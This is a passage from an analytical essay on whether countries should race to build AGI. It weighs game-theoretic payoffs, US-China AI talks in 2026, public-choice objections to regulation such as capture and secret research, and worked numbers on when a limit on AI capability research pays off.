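Some people conclude that a country shouldn't hold back at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view before rejecting it. It rests on four premises:

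- Companies can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI before its rivals do will be able to dominate them.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that power.
- At least one rival is already racing or is likely to start.

If all four are true, a democratic country that slows down might let an authoritarian one rule the world permanently. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters of racing also argue that it would bring cures sooner and that some safety research needs stronger models.

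Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claims about domination and rivals. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate another, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before then. AI that improved itself very quickly could create such a lead, but it would also be more likely to end up under nobody's control.

They also argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. AI that can locate nuclear submarines might tempt a country to strike first. And even if AI did what its developers intended, a rival might still start a war to stop it.

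Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument in payoffs. In the case for racing, two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff to 1 each if both race, because of the danger, and to 3 for a country that races alone, because it may not be able to dominate.

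They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but with their numbers it is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices give a payoff of 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival would certainly race against a country that raced, holding back would be better only if it gave the rival more than a one-in-three chance of holding back too. That figure is only illustrative, since they warn that the order of the payoffs matters more than their size. They also decline to say what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what.

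In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. By November 2026, US officials were openly describing a race. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), a news story about the US Treasury secretary, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is his administration's term for AI. Statements like this make the premise about rivals more plausible, at least as seen from Beijing, but they don't show that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down.

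### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at their May 2026 summit to start government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. After their September summit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except in what they call the technology.

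In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Another round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control (Global Times,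 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

These announcements don't limit capability research or provide for inspections. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but no country would use it to report its own secret programme. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. By late November 2026, the two governments had begun to discuss the risks of AI while still competing to build it.

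### When governments serve themselves

The planner discussed so far has good intentions, but economists who study public choice assume that politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as companies do. Their work suggests four objections to letting a government set the pace of AI.

**Companies may capture the regulator.** In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't allowed any new major airlines since it began work in 1938. An AI regulator would depend on the leading labs for information and probably for staff, and might set standards that only those labs could afford to meet. Stigler's theory underlies the complaint that pacing would create a cartel.

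Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that capture is a matter of degree and that governments can limit it. A captured regulator can also be better for the public than none, but only when the labs' research does the public more harm than good. In the three-lab example, a regulator that served only the labs would cut their effort from 9 to 7, and the public would gain 12. But if each unit of effort brought the public a benefit of 7 instead of 3, the public would lose 12 from the same cut while the labs gained 6.

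**Rules may outlast the reason for them.** Robert Higgs (1987) argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* that governments take on new powers in a crisis and give back only some of them afterward. New York's rent control began as a wartime measure in 1943 and still covers some apartments. A limit on AI could similarly survive long after researchers had made AI safe, because officials and incumbent companies would benefit from keeping it.

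Governments can relax safety rules as they learn more about the risks, as happened in biology. In 1974, leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 but relaxed them within a few years, as researchers learned that the work was safer than they had feared. Knowing when to relax rules may be harder with AI, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that stronger models are safe.

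**Control over the pace may give someone too much power.** The economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that attempts to prevent global catastrophes could lead to a world government, which might become a permanent dictatorship. He argued that rival free countries make dictatorships less stable, partly because people can see a better alternative abroad. An agency that decided who could train the most powerful models might keep them for its own government or deny them to its opponents.

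The main reply is that a race can also concentrate power. If AGI lets its owner dominate everyone else, the winner of a race would have more power than any regulator. A government can also limit capability research without controlling the models itself, and it can have separate bodies set limits, inspect companies and hear appeals. This protection is weaker for a worldwide limit, because an authority strong enough to enforce one on every country would be hard for any country to resist.

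**Research may continue in secret.** Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman (2006) showed in *The Market for Illegal Goods* that taxing a legal product can reduce its use more than banning it, even though some producers hide from the tax. A ban on capability research could likewise drive it into secret projects that publish nothing and admit no inspectors. Governments hide research too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

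Companies have already found ways around limits on chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says new US rules address arrangements that let Chinese organisations rent computing power instead of buying restricted chips. For now, the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better chips, better methods and training spread across many sites will eventually make such centres unnecessary. That gives governments a reason to set up inspections while the largest training runs still need them.

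### An imperfect planner and an imperfect market

Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, criticised economists for comparing a real market with an ideal, finding a fault, and concluding that government should step in. He called this the "nirvana approach". The fair comparison is between the real market and what a real government would do. By the same standard, critics of government who reject a limit on AI have to show that the limit officials would actually set is worse than leaving the choice to the labs, not just that officials would set it badly.

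The three-lab example shows how competent a government would have to be to do better than the labs. The labs' own choice has a total value of 13.5, the best limit has a value of 37.5, and stopping all research has a value of zero. If a government would either set the best limit or overreact and stop all research, putting it in charge would be better on average if it chose the best limit more than 36 percent of the time.

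The government might also be wrong about the danger. Compared with the labs' own choice, limiting each lab to 5 units produces a gain of 24 if capability research is as dangerous as people believe, but a loss of about 62 if it is only a tenth as dangerous. A permanent limit is therefore worthwhile only if people are at least 72 percent sure that the danger is as high as they believe.

Suppose instead that, if the danger were low, the government would find this out a fifth of the way through and lift the limit. The loss from a mistaken limit would fall to about 12, and being 34 percent sure of the danger would be enough to justify a limit. A fixed end date wouldn't have this effect, because it would cut the gain from a justified limit by as much as the loss from a mistaken one. People who doubt that a government would ever lift a limit can therefore reasonably ask for much stronger evidence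 of danger before supporting one.
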